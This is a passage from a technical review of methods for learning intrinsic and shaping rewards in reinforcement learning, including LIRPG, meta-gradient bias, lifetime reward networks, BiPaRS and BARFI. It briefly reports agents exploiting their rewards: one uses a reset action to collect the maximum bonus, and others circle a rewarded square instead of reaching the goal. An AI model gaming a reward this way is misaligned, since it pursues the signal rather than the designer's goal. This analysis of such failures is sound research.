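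The Atari comparison favors LIRPG because LIRPG got more tuning than the baseline. Both agents used the default policy settings of a public A2C implementation, but for LIRPG the researchers also tried six values of λ and four values of a coefficient in the reward module's loss, then plotted the best of these 24 combinations for each game. If the bonus had no effect, and the 24 averages and the baseline's average differed only by independent noise of the same size, the best of the 24 would still beat the baseline on a given game with probability 24/25, and on all 15 games about 54% of the time. Winning on every game is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the gains of 2% to 5% on five games could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 189% gain on Up'n Down. For the live bonus, the researchers did a smaller search, trying four values on two games and using the best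 one on all 15.

A later multi-agent experiment with LIRPG and PPO avoided this kind of selection by tuning on three random seeds and evaluating on ten others (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The MuJoCo comparison is fairer because LIRPG used the same settings on all five robots, while the live bonus was set to the best of four values for each. In another test on these robots, the policy trained on the learned bonus alone and never received the extrinsic reward directly. It did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A live bonus alone could not have taught the robots to move forward, so the learned bonus must have contained information about the task, which could only have come from the outer loop.

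### A method from hyperparameter tuning

A bonus that arrives at every step can help a lot when the extrinsic reward is delayed. Stadie, Zhang and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, tested LIRPG on standard MuJoCo tasks, where the extrinsic reward also arrives at every step. Using the original code, they found that LIRPG did not improve PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. They suggested that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse. They had avoided the delayed-reward tasks because those rewards arrive on a fixed schedule, whereas an agent typically gets a truly sparse reward for making major progress.

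The method for learning a bonus reward comes from the tuning of hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that ordinary training leaves fixed. Tuning them also involves two levels. Training fits a model's weights under the current settings, and the error on separate validation data measures how good those settings are. In reward learning, the learned reward replaces the settings, and the extrinsic return replaces the validation error.

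Stadie and colleagues wrote out the full derivative of the extrinsic return with respect to the reward parameters. One term passes through the latest policy update and is exactly the gradient LIRPG uses. Another term, which LIRPG omits, passes through all the earlier updates. Further terms appear if the policy network receives the reward parameters as an input.

The policy network takes the reward network's last-layer weights as an input, following a tuning method called Self-Tuning Networks. These weights determine how the policy network scales and shifts the signals in its own final layer. The aim is to learn the best-response function, which maps each reward to the policy that training on it would produce. Random noise added to the weights during training exposes the policy to a range of similar rewards. The outer loop can then differentiate through this input instead of through the training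 steps. A further loss term keeps the total learned reward over each stretch of behavior close to the total extrinsic reward.

Over five runs per task, this method ended with higher extrinsic returns than both PPO and LIRPG on every task tested. On several tasks it was behind during the first half of training, perhaps because the best-response function was still inaccurate. In a comparison of different parts of the derivative on Hopper, the term that passes through the new input worked better alone than together with the others, and better than the LIRPG term.

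These gains may have another explanation. Once the reward parameters feed into the policy network, they are also policy parameters. Changing them to raise the extrinsic return is then an ordinary policy gradient step on the extrinsic reward, whether or not the learned reward is a useful training signal. The Hopper comparison can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require a policy that has the same extra input but trains on the extrinsic reward alone.

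### The cost of looking one update ahead

LIRPG evaluates a bonus by how well the policy performs after one update. If a bonus for exploring lowers the return now and raises it thousands of updates later, a one-step derivative reflects only the initial drop. The Boxes search did not have this problem, because it scored each reward function by the agent's performance over its whole lifetime.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect in learning-rate tuning. The training error is like a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Noisy updates bounce the weights between the sides. Reducing the learning rate dampens the bouncing and lowers the error at once, but it also slows progress along the floor, where most of the long-term improvement lies. Tuning for the error only a few steps ahead therefore cuts the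 learning rate far too early. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, tuning on standard image datasets produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) trained a reinforcement learning agent in a grid world with two objects, worth 1 and −1, that swapped values every 100,000 steps. An agent without memory has to keep exploring to notice the swap. A meta-gradient tuned the entropy bonus that keeps the policy random. When the outer signal had no entropy term of its own, the agent became too greedy and failed.

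The obvious remedy is to differentiate through more updates. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) tried this in the game Snake, using the meta-gradient to tune four settings of the learner, including the discount factor. They kept only the first update and discarded the rest after computing the derivative, so the number of updates affected only the meta-gradient.

| Updates differentiated through | Final return | Spread of the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
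|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Weighted mix of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Weighted mix of 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

A longer horizon improves the average direction of the meta-gradient, but it also makes individual estimates noisier, and eventually the noise outweighs the gain. The mixtures take a weighted average of the derivatives for different horizons, with more weight on the shorter ones, which preserved the return and removed most of the noise. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the one-update runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.

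### Where bias enters

Averaging many estimates cancels noise but not bias. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) identified two sources of bias in meta-gradients. The paper defined the correct value as the derivative through exact policy updates, averaged over all possible episodes, whereas real updates use a finite sample of episodes.

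Compositional bias is one source of error in the outer gradient. It arises because the outer gradient depends nonlinearly on the new weights. Even when those weights are right on average, the gradient's average over many sampled updates differs from its value at the average update. In the two-action example with a step size of 10, a single episode either moves the logit gap to 5 or leaves it at 0. The average gap is 2.5, where the slope of the outer signal is 0.070. The average of the slopes at 5 and 0 is 0.128, almost twice as much. With a step size of 1, the two figures are 0.246 and 0.243, so the bias nearly disappears. Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on this bias that grows with the learning rate, the noise in the policy gradient and the number of updates. Using four times as many episodes per update halves the limit.

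The other source of bias appears only with two or more policy updates. The first update changes the policy, which changes the episodes that the second update learns from. Automatic differentiation treats the recorded episodes as fixed and misses this effect, so its estimate of the policy Hessian is biased. A one-step method such as LIRPG needs no Hessian for the policy update, because it treats the weights before that update as fixed. It therefore avoids this bias but not the compositional one.

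Liu and colleagues checked this by running LIRPG on small random decision problems for which they could compute the exact meta-gradient. With one update, plain automatic differentiation matched the exact meta-gradient about as well as an estimator with a corrected Hessian. With five updates, its correlation with the exact meta-gradient was low, while the corrected estimator's was still fairly high. On Atari games, they used three-step meta-gradients to tune the discount factor and a related setting. The correction raised scores substantially, and without it this tuning could do worse than A2C with no tuning.

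Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, disputed the Hessian correction. They argued that the derivative should go through the sampled update, because an agent never takes the exact one. Automatic differentiation computes the Hessian of that sampled update correctly, and the correction adds bias. The compositional bias is not an error under this definition either, because the goal is to average over sampled updates. The disagreement is largely about which derivative to estimate.

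Vuorio and colleagues argue that many methods, including LIRPG, leave out a sampling correction that credits the reward for changing the data that later updates learn from. The correction is zero for a single update but not over a whole training run. In a simple test problem, an estimator that included the correction and covered all 79 updates was unbiased, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the one-step estimator. In a grid world, the number of updates mattered more than the correction. Vuorio and colleagues found serious drawbacks in every estimator they tried, including evolutionary search, though their test problems were few and simple.

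### Later remedies

Flennerhag and colleagues found a way for the outer loop to look further ahead. After the update being judged, the learner makes several more updates, and the policy it reaches becomes a fixed target. The outer loop then adjusts the learner's settings so that the earlier policy would have been closer to the target. Because the target is fixed, the outer loop doesn't have to differentiate through the additional updates.

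Adding the method to an agent that already tuned its own settings with one-step meta-gradients raised the median score on 57 Atari games from about 350% of human performance to about 610%. This was a record at the time for agents that learn without a model of the game. Roughly 30% of the gain came from the longer horizon, and the rest came from changes that made the outer problem easier to optimize. The tuned settings included the discount factor and the weights of the loss terms, but not the extrinsic reward.

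*Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) identified a simpler mistake in methods that tune the discount factor. These methods used one network to predict returns for both levels, although the two levels discount the future differently. In a toy problem that required patience, the error pushed the discount factor down when it should have gone up, and the agent settled on a short-sighted policy. Adding a second prediction for the outer level corrected the error. LIRPG did not have this flaw because it already used a separate network to predict extrinsic returns.

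LIRPG also works only with policy gradient learners, because its derivative passes through their update rule. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a successor called EXPLORS. Its derivation starts from an update much like LIRPG's but, only for taking the derivative, replaces the real learner with a simplified one that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The resulting rule for adjusting the bonus contains no policy gradient, so it works with any reinforcement learning agent.

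## Learning one reward over many agent lifetimes

LIRPG improves a bonus for one agent while that agent learns, so the bonus fits the agent's current policy. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues wanted a reward that new agents could reuse. They returned to the 2010 optimal reward problem, which scores a reward by how well agents do over their whole lifetimes, and replaced its exhaustive search with meta-gradients.

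### Training across lifetimes

Each simulated lifetime starts with a randomly initialized policy and a task sampled from a distribution. It lasts for a fixed number of episodes, from 50 to 5,000 depending on the experiment. When it ends, the researchers discard the policy and keep only the reward network.

During a lifetime, policy gradient steps update the policy as in LIRPG, but they use only the learned reward, summed to the end of each episode. The extrinsic reward affects the policy only through the reward network, a recurrent network whose memory lasts the whole lifetime. This network takes the history of states, actions, extrinsic rewards and episode endings so far and outputs the reward for the latest step. The policy's only input is the current state, so apart from what its weights have learned, any memory of earlier episodes has to come from the reward network.

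The outer signal is the lifetime return, the discounted sum of extrinsic rewards up to the end of the lifetime, continuing across episode boundaries:

G_life(t) = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The reward parameters φ then follow the gradient

∇φ J = the average of G_life(t) · ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · ∇φ θₜ.

As in LIRPG, the last factor is the effect of the reward parameters on the policy's weights. But here the weights θₜ depend on all the earlier updates in the lifetime, which can number in the thousands. Zheng and colleagues differentiate through only five of them. In their longest experiment, each update used 16 steps of experience, so the derivative covers 80 steps of a lifetime that can last 500,000.

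The algorithm can't wait for the end of a lifetime to find out the return either. A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, predicts the remaining lifetime return from the same history. After n steps of real rewards, its prediction stands in for the rest:

G_life(t) ≈ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ V(history up to step t + n)

Training moves V's earlier predictions toward these estimates. The algorithm traces a reward's effect on the policy through only five updates, but V lets it count the later consequences of the resulting actions. The outer discount factor of 0.99 limits how much distant consequences count, since an extrinsic reward 500 steps away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

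### What the rewards encoded about exploration

The "Random ABC" world shows why the outer signal has to span episodes. A 5 × 5 room contains three objects, and reaching one of them ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that object's value. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the simulator draws the value of A between −1 and 1, of B between −0.5 and 0, and of C between 0 and 0.5. C is the best choice for a single episode because its value averages 0.25, while A's averages 0. An agent that always goes to C earns 12.5 per lifetime on average. An agent that tries A, then C, and then sticks with the better one earns about 0.40 per episode from the third episode on, or about 19 over the lifetime. An outer signal that ends with the episode includes the average loss from trying A instead of C, but not the later gain.

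Zheng and colleagues hand-coded this second strategy as a near-optimal reference, and agents trained on the learned reward came close to it. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward favored going to A in the first episode, C in the second and A again from the third. If the agent had gone to C first, the reward favored A next. Going to B earned negative rewards throughout.

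In "Empty Rooms", the agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in one cell of a four-room grid for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. Agents learned faster from this reward than from the extrinsic reward or from a count-based bonus, which rewards visits to rarely seen states. The count-based bonus and a curiosity bonus also led to exploration, but they kept distracting the agent after it found the goal. The learned reward could stop encouraging exploration because every lifetime in training had exactly one goal.

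"Key-Box" adds a key that the agent must fetch before it can open any of three boxes. The positions change every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as possible.

In the fourth world, objects A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for going to the better object turned negative. This made the policy more random, and the agent recovered quickly after the swap.

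Removing the reward network's access to the history reduced performance in all four worlds. Replacing the lifetime return with the return of a single episode reduced it in every world except Empty Rooms.

The comparison with exploration bonuses is unequal because agents with those bonuses start each lifetime with nothing learned from earlier ones. The reward network for Random ABC was trained for 200,000 updates on 64 parallel lifetimes, or about 256 million steps of experience, whereas a single lifetime has at most 500 steps. Other meta-learning methods provide a fairer comparison. The learned reward beat MAML, which learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt in a few updates. RL², which trains a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory of the whole lifetime, did better than the learned reward early on because its policy had already learned to navigate the grid, but the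 two ended at a similar level. Passing on a policy is therefore more efficient if neither the task distribution nor the agent will change.

### Handing the reward to other learners

Zheng and colleagues argue that a policy stores "how" to behave, while a reward stores "what" to strive for, and that the second kind of knowledge should survive a change of agent. They tested this in Random ABC by training new agents on a finished reward network under three changes:

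- The actions for left and right traded places, as did those for up and down.
- The agent gained four diagonal moves.
- The agent used Q-learning, although the reward network had been fitted to actor-critic agents, which learn by policy gradients.

The reward helped the new agents in all three cases. MAML and RL² could be compared only in the first, where the actions were swapped, and both did poorly. They could not be compared in the other two because their policies have no outputs for additional actions and are tied to their own learning methods.

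The swapped-action test is less demanding for the reward than it looks, because a policy with random weights starts with no association between its outputs and directions of movement. As long as the reward depends only on where the agent goes, swapping the actions makes no difference to an untrained agent, and the new agents should do as well on average as the old ones. The test does confirm that the network rewarded changes of state rather than particular actions. LIRPG's reward network for Atari produced a separate bonus for each action, so swapping the actions would have attached those bonuses to the wrong ones. MAML and RL² had trained with only one meaning for each action, so nothing in their training favored checking what each action did.

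The Q-learning result is better evidence, because a Q-learner turns rewards into behavior using a different rule. But all three tests used the same small room and the same distribution of object values.

Just before a swap, the learned reward penalizes the object that is still worth the most, so it can't be describing "what" the designer wants. It is closer to a teaching plan for a learner that adapts at a certain speed. A faster learner would presumably need less warning, but Zheng and colleagues did not test transfer in that world. The rewards from 2010 were also fitted to one agent's limits.

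In *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the transfer tests had used only grid worlds, and tried other tasks. They evolved a separate reward network for each task, over 50 rounds with 16 candidates each. The outer signal was the number of training steps an agent needed to solve the task, plus a penalty if it did not solve it. They then trained a different kind of learner with the evolved rewards.

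| Task | Learner during the search | New learner | Result with the better reward designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking (a grid) | Q-learning | SARSA | Much faster learning |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | DDQN | Dueling DDQN | Much faster learning |
| MountainCar, continuous version | TD3 | PPO | Moderately faster learning |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | TD3 | PPO | Higher final performance |

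The first two changes are small. SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning, and Dueling DDQN differs from DDQN mainly in network layout. TD3 and PPO are further apart, since TD3 learns from stored experience and PPO from fresh episodes. Yet it was on the first two tasks that the new learner's policy, under some reward designs, first improved and then got worse. Ferreira and colleagues could not explain this and suggested stopping the training early.

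### Reinforcement learning in the outer loop

Meta-gradients require a policy update that the outer loop can differentiate. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black box meta-learning intrinsic rewards for sparse-reward environments*, removed this requirement by treating the reward network as an agent. Its observation is the history of the policy's lifetime, its action is the reward it gives the policy at each step, and its own reward is the policy's extrinsic return. They train it with PPO, and the outer loop treats the policy's updates as part of an unpredictable environment.

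To explore, the network draws each reward from a normal distribution during training, and at test time it outputs the mean. A reward can't affect the policy until the next policy update, so when the outer loop assigns credit to a reward, it ignores any extrinsic reward that arrives before that update. The method needs no second derivatives and works with any inner learner, including PPO, for which meta-gradients would take a lot of computation. Learning is probably noisier than with meta-gradients, because the outer loop has to discover by trial and error what a meta-gradient would calculate. Pappalardo and colleagues did not measure this trade-off.

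They tested the method on MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. The arm was not given the goal's location. The reward network's input included only a sparse extrinsic reward, which gives a bonus when the arm first reaches the goal and subtracts 0.2 at the end of a failed episode. The outer signal, however, was a detailed hand-designed reward, so someone still has to write such a reward for the training tasks, though not for the new ones.

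On three tasks (reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button), a new policy had 4,000 steps to learn. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained on the detailed reward, and policies trained on the sparse reward made little or no progress. Success was as high on 50 new goal or object positions as on the 50 used in training. These results come from three runs for the learned reward and five for the others. Each lifetime lasted only eight episodes and two PPO updates, so the experiments can't show whether the method handles exploration over hundreds of episodes, as in Zheng's worlds.

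Transfer to new kinds of task was much weaker. After training on ten kinds, such as opening a window or sweeping a puck off a table, the learned reward still improved random policies on five others, but success rates were considerably lower. A learned advantage, which rates each step separately and goes directly into the PPO update, did slightly better than the learned reward on the training tasks but had the same weakness on new ones. More variety in the training tasks may not be enough to fix this. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another kind of meta-learner, trained on 45 MetaWorld tasks, that also failed on the benchmark's five held-out manipulation tasks.

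### Transfer tests in 2025 and 2026

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained different learners with a learned intrinsic reward on a larger scale than these experiments. In *disco rl*, a large-scale project that includes five of Zheng's 2020 co-authors, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used meta-gradients from a large population of agents to learn an update rule rather than a reward. A rule learned on 57 Atari games worked in game worlds not used in training and for agents with many more parameters. The rule changes how an agent learns from the environment's reward but not the reward itself, so its success doesn't show that a learned reward would transfer as well.

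Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a reward found by search on a new task, though on a small scale and with the same PPO learner. The reward is a bonus with 12 parameters, based on four "needs" that an agent relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. Metoyer used an evolutionary algorithm, with random sampling for comparison, to search for good parameters on two grid-world tasks with keys and doors. The new task has several doors and a key in a side room.

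| Bonus added to the task reward | Average success rate over training | Runs that solved the held-out task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Novelty bonus | 6.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Found by random search | 29.8% | 0 of 20 |
| Found by evolutionary search | 45.7% | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed, with events specific to this task | 76.8% | 20 of 20 |

The evolved bonus carried over to the new task, but a designer who knew which key and door mattered did better.

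Metoyer then gave new agents one extra action that set all their needs to zero. On a task from the search, the average success rate fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents without any bonus reached in separate runs. Using the reset action at the start earns a bonus of 0.64, the maximum for an entire episode. Three of the four needs never build up again within the episode, so fetching the key or opening the door afterward earns no bonus. Zheng's agents had also received new actions, but these were diagonal moves, which could not alter what the reward network measured.

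## Deciding how far to trust a designer's hints

Engineers often know something useful about a task, as the designer of the hand-made bonus in Metoyer's test did, and add it as a hint in the form of an extra reward, called a shaping reward. But a hint can be wrong, and even a sensible one can be given too much weight. In the video game Doom, a designer may want to reward an agent for picking up objects and penalize it for losing health or ammunition, but has no rule for choosing the amounts. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed that the designer supply the hint and an outer loop learn how much weight to give it, using the true, or extrinsic, reward.

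### Hints that leave the goal alone

An older approach restricts the form of the hint so that it can't change which behavior is best. Without this restriction, a designer might give an agent 100 points for reaching the goal in a grid and add 50 points for entering a central square on the way. The agent could then earn 50 points every second step by stepping in and out of that square, so it would have little reason to go on to the goal.

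In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed giving hints in the form of the Φ terms described earlier, which leave the optimal policies unchanged. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), higher for more promising states, and the agent receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′. Suppose the central square has potential 50, its neighbors have potential 0, and γ is 0.99. Entering the square then pays 49.5 and leaving it costs 50. The cost comes one step later, so after discounting it also counts as 49.5, and the round trip earns nothing.

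The same cancellation happens on every path. From step t to the end of the episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] + γ[γΦ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)] + γ²[γΦ(sₜ₊₃) − Φ(sₜ₊₂)] + … = −Φ(sₜ),

provided the final state has potential 0. The agent is already in sₜ when it chooses its action, so the best option stays the best.

Potential-based shaping is safe, but *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) lists several limits. The potential cannot depend on actions, so a designer can't use it to recommend an action directly. In Q-learning, it only changes the starting values of the table. In policy gradient methods it does even less, because the average update stays the same. The shaped return from sₜ differs from the original by −Φ(sₜ) whatever the agent does, and adding the same number to every action's return doesn't change which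 actions the average update favors.

The noise in the updates can change, however. In the earlier two-action example, when both actions are equally likely, the update to the logit gap is 0.5 after A and 0 after B, averaging 0.25. If the starting state has a potential of 0.5, both updates become 0.25 and the noise disappears. With a potential of 2, they become −0.5 and 1, which have the same average but nine times the original variance. Gupta and colleagues note that a popular choice of potential, the return of the best possible policy, may be much too high for an agent's poor initial policy.

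The designer also chooses the potential Φ without considering the learning algorithm. In the 2010 experiments, limited agents did better with changed goals, which a potential can't provide.

### BiPaRS: a weight for every situation

Hu and colleagues accept hints of any form. Their method, BiPaRS (bilevel optimization of parameterized reward shaping), multiplies the hint f by a learned weight:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + w_φ(s, a) · f(s, a)

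A small neural network with parameters φ computes the weight, which can differ between states and between actions. The lower level trains the policy on r̃, and the upper level adjusts φ to raise the return in the true reward r. A weight of 1 leaves the hint unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses it. An earlier method learned one weight for each of several hints, but it assumed that all of them were helpful and made the weights add up to 1.

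The two-action example shows why a reversed hint can be useful. Suppose a mistaken designer gives a hint of 1 for action B and 0 for action A. With weight w, the reward gap between A and B is 1 − w. At w = 1 the hint cancels the true reward, and the agent chooses at random. The hypergradient with respect to w is −0.25, so the outer loop lowers the weight. At w = 0 the hint has no effect and the agent picks A 73% of the time, but the hypergradient is still about −0.20, so the weight keeps falling. Once w is negative, the hint penalizes B, and at w = −4 the agent picks A 99.3% of the time.

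Hu and colleagues tried three ways of estimating how the weights affect the policy.

- Explicit mapping gives the weights to the policy network as an additional input, so that the derivative can pass through that input. It is the cheapest method. But the weights then also act as policy parameters, which creates the same ambiguity as in the method of Stadie and colleagues.
- Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. The derivative of each weight is multiplied by the hint itself, so a weight has no effect where the hint is 0.
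- Incremental meta-gradient learning also keeps a running record of how φ influenced all earlier updates. After each update, it multiplies the old record by a matrix that contains the policy's second derivatives, then adds the effect of the latest update.

The computation required by the third method grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters, so for a simulated humanoid robot Hu and colleagues had to shrink the policy network and leave out the second derivatives.

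Most of their tests used CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 when an episode ends in a fall and 0 otherwise. A helpful hint pays 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leans. When the agent had only two possible pushes, PPO balanced the pole for about 170 steps without the hint and nearly 200 with it. Adding the hint without adjusting its weight also worked. When the agent could push with any strength, the hint's average weight rose from 1 to 1.5 with the one-step meta-gradient and to 1.8 with the incremental one.

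In the next test, the designer's hint was harmful: it penalized the agent by 0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's lean. Agents that used the hint as given did poorly throughout, as did agents using an existing method that converts any hint into potentials. When agents could push with any strength, explicit mapping reached 130 steps and the two meta-gradient methods reached about 180, close to PPO without a hint. When agents could choose between only two pushes, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO without a hint, because their weights had become negative. New policies that used the final weights from the start learned faster still.

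Random hints were harder to handle. Hu and colleagues drew them from the range −1 to 1, so similar situations could receive opposite advice. Explicit mapping reached about 170 steps when the agent could push with any strength. When it could choose between only two pushes, all three methods reached about 150. That beat the other ways of using the hint but fell short of the 170 that PPO reached with no hint, so the outer loop only partly offset the harm from the random hints.

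BiPaRS also benefited from settings chosen to suit the hints. Hu and colleagues made the learning rate of the weights 50 times higher in the tests with harmful and random hints than in the test with the helpful hint, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who doesn't know whether a hint is good wouldn't know which rate to use.

The first two CartPole tests, in which the hint was entirely good or entirely bad, were simple enough that agents learned better and faster with a single weight for all states than with any version of BiPaRS. With a single weight, the outer loop only had to find the right sign and size of one number. Weights that vary by state helped when the hint was good for a pole leaning right and bad for a pole leaning left. BiPaRS did best in that test, and its weights differed considerably between states.

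Hu and colleagues also tested five simulated robots with a hint that can conflict with moving fast because it discourages strong forces in the joints. On the one-legged Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods first reduced the forces, then increased them again, and finished with much higher scores than the comparison methods. Hu and colleagues concede that their scores may be below the best published ones because the hint makes the tasks harder. Giving the hint a weight of 0 would have removed that difficulty, so the outer loop had probably not learned to ignore the hint completely.

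### BARFI: differentiating at convergence

BARFI (behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization), the method of Gupta and colleagues, gives the outer loop more to adjust:

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r(s, a) + φ₃(s) · f(s, a)

φ₃ is the weight on the hint, φ₂ rescales the true reward, and φ₁ is a separate learned reward that can guide the agent where the hint is 0. In the smaller experiments, all three were linear functions of state features.

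The outer loop also learns the discount factor that the policy uses during training, and subtracts a penalty proportional to it from the true return. Many reward functions, including one that ignores the designer's hint, can lead to the same final policy. The penalty favors those that give prompt, useful feedback, because an agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to the future and can do well only if each immediate reward indicates which action is best. Favoring frequent rewards wouldn't be enough, since a reward of −1 at every step before the goal is frequent but doesn't indicate which actions lead to the goal.

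BARFI computes the hypergradient by implicit differentiation, using the condition that the average policy update is zero at convergence. This gives

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹A,

where H is the derivative of the update with respect to the policy parameters θ, and A is its derivative with respect to φ. In the two-action example, H is −0.25 and A is 0.25 at the start, so dθ/dφ is 1, matching the earlier result that the logit gap follows the reward gap exactly.

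For a neural network, H is too large to invert or even to store. Gupta and colleagues approximate its inverse by the first terms of a Neumann series, the matrix version of

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, for a between 0 and 1.

The approximation starts with the policy gradient of the true return, a single vector, and multiplies it by one term after another, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. The experiments used six terms. With six terms, the estimate of 1/a is 1.97 instead of 2 when a = 0.5, but 5.9 instead of 100 when a = 0.01. The approximation can therefore badly underestimate the effect of φ in directions where the policy's objective is nearly flat.

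BARFI starts with a warm-up in which the agent learns from the plain sum of the true reward and the hint. It then repeatedly collects three new episodes, uses them to update φ, and makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes. The policy may not converge in 15 updates. Gupta and colleagues argue that the resulting error stays limited if the policy is close to its optimum, and they start each round from the previous policy to keep it close.

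The experiments compared BARFI with adding the hint directly to the reward and with using it as a potential. One CartPole hint rewarded the agent for copying a controller that solves the task, and another rewarded it for doing the opposite. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it receives a reward of 1 only at the top. One hint rewarded the car for pushing in its current direction of motion, which is known to work, and the other rewarded it for speed. The figures are average true returns, with a maximum of 500 for CartPole and 1 for MountainCar.

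| Task and hint | BARFI | Hint added directly | Hint as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, copy the good controller | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| CartPole, do the opposite | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, push in the direction of motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, go fast | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was slightly behind when the CartPole hint was good, but it was the only method that did well in all four cases.

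The strange results for potentials on CartPole come from hints that depend on the action, which the 1999 guarantee does not cover. If the potential is Φ(s, a), the extra rewards from step t add up to −Φ(sₜ, aₜ), which differs between actions. The good hint was 5 for the controller's action and −1 for the other, so using it as a potential reversed the advice, and the agent lost 5 for following it and gained 1 for ignoring it. The guarantee does cover the MountainCar hint for speed, which depends only on the state, but the agent still never learned to reach the top. A potential does not change the average policy gradient, and before the car first reaches the top, that average gives it no direction.

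In the grid with 50 points for the central square, agents trained on the unmodified hint learned to circle the center, while BARFI learned to penalize entering it. In another version of the grid, the hint led the agent toward the goal in one region but held it back near the start, and the learned weights cancelled the misleading part. On the HalfCheetah robot, all methods learned when the penalty for using energy had its usual size. When Gupta and colleagues made it four times as large, only BARFI and a variant that unrolls the policy updates made progress. In this test, BARFI kept the discount factor fixed and learned one weight for the whole penalty. As expected, unrolling became more computationally demanding as the number of inner updates grew.

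Gupta and colleagues list one group of settings for each task, so they don't appear to have retuned BARFI for each hint. But the method has many settings, including the length of the warm-up and the number of terms in the series, and they chose values by trying many combinations on each task. The experiments, including the baselines, took a total of 15 to 16 years of single-threaded processor time.

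Gupta and colleagues also proved that a learned reward can correct flaws in the learner. The usual policy gradient leaves out a discount for later steps and isn't the exact gradient of any objective. They constructed a reward that, with a discount factor of 0, makes the flawed update equal to the correct one. The result resembles the proof by Sorg and colleagues that a reward can make up for a bad planning model. But the constructed reward contains the current policy's action values, so it would have to change whenever the policy does. The proof also doesn't show that an outer loop would find this reward.

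### When the true reward is too rare

These outer loops learn from the true rewards that the agent receives. If every true reward so far has been 0, every return in the outer gradient is also 0, and the gradient provides no information for improving the learned reward. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022) made this criticism of LIRPG in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*. The same problem follows from the formulas of BiPaRS and BARFI.

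In BiPaRS, the weights would stay at their starting value of 1. In BARFI, the penalties on the parameters and the discount factor would still have an effect, but nothing would indicate whether the hint was good. Because BARFI's warm-up also uses the plain sum, both methods begin by trusting the designer. A good hint can lead the agent to its first true reward, and the outer loop can start from there.

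A bad hint can prevent that first reward. Suppose the mistaken hint for action B in the two-action example is 10 instead of 1. At a weight of 1, the reward gap is 1 − 10 = −9, and the trained agent picks A about once in 8,100 episodes. In all other episodes it earns a true reward of 0, so the weight doesn't change. The average hypergradient still points the right way, but it comes entirely from the rare episodes in which the agent picks A. A smaller starting weight would make this problem less likely, but it would also weaken a good hint.

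The experiments hardly test this case. In the CartPole version that Hu and colleagues used, an agent with a harmful hint falls often, and each fall gives it a reward of −1 to learn from. MountainCar comes closer because its only reward is at the top. But the agent that simply added the hint for speed had an average return of 0.63, so BARFI had successes to learn from.

Devidze and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding exploration that doesn't depend on the true reward. Their method, EXPLORS, the successor to LIRPG mentioned earlier, uses no hint from a designer and trains the agent on a sum of three terms:

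r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s′)

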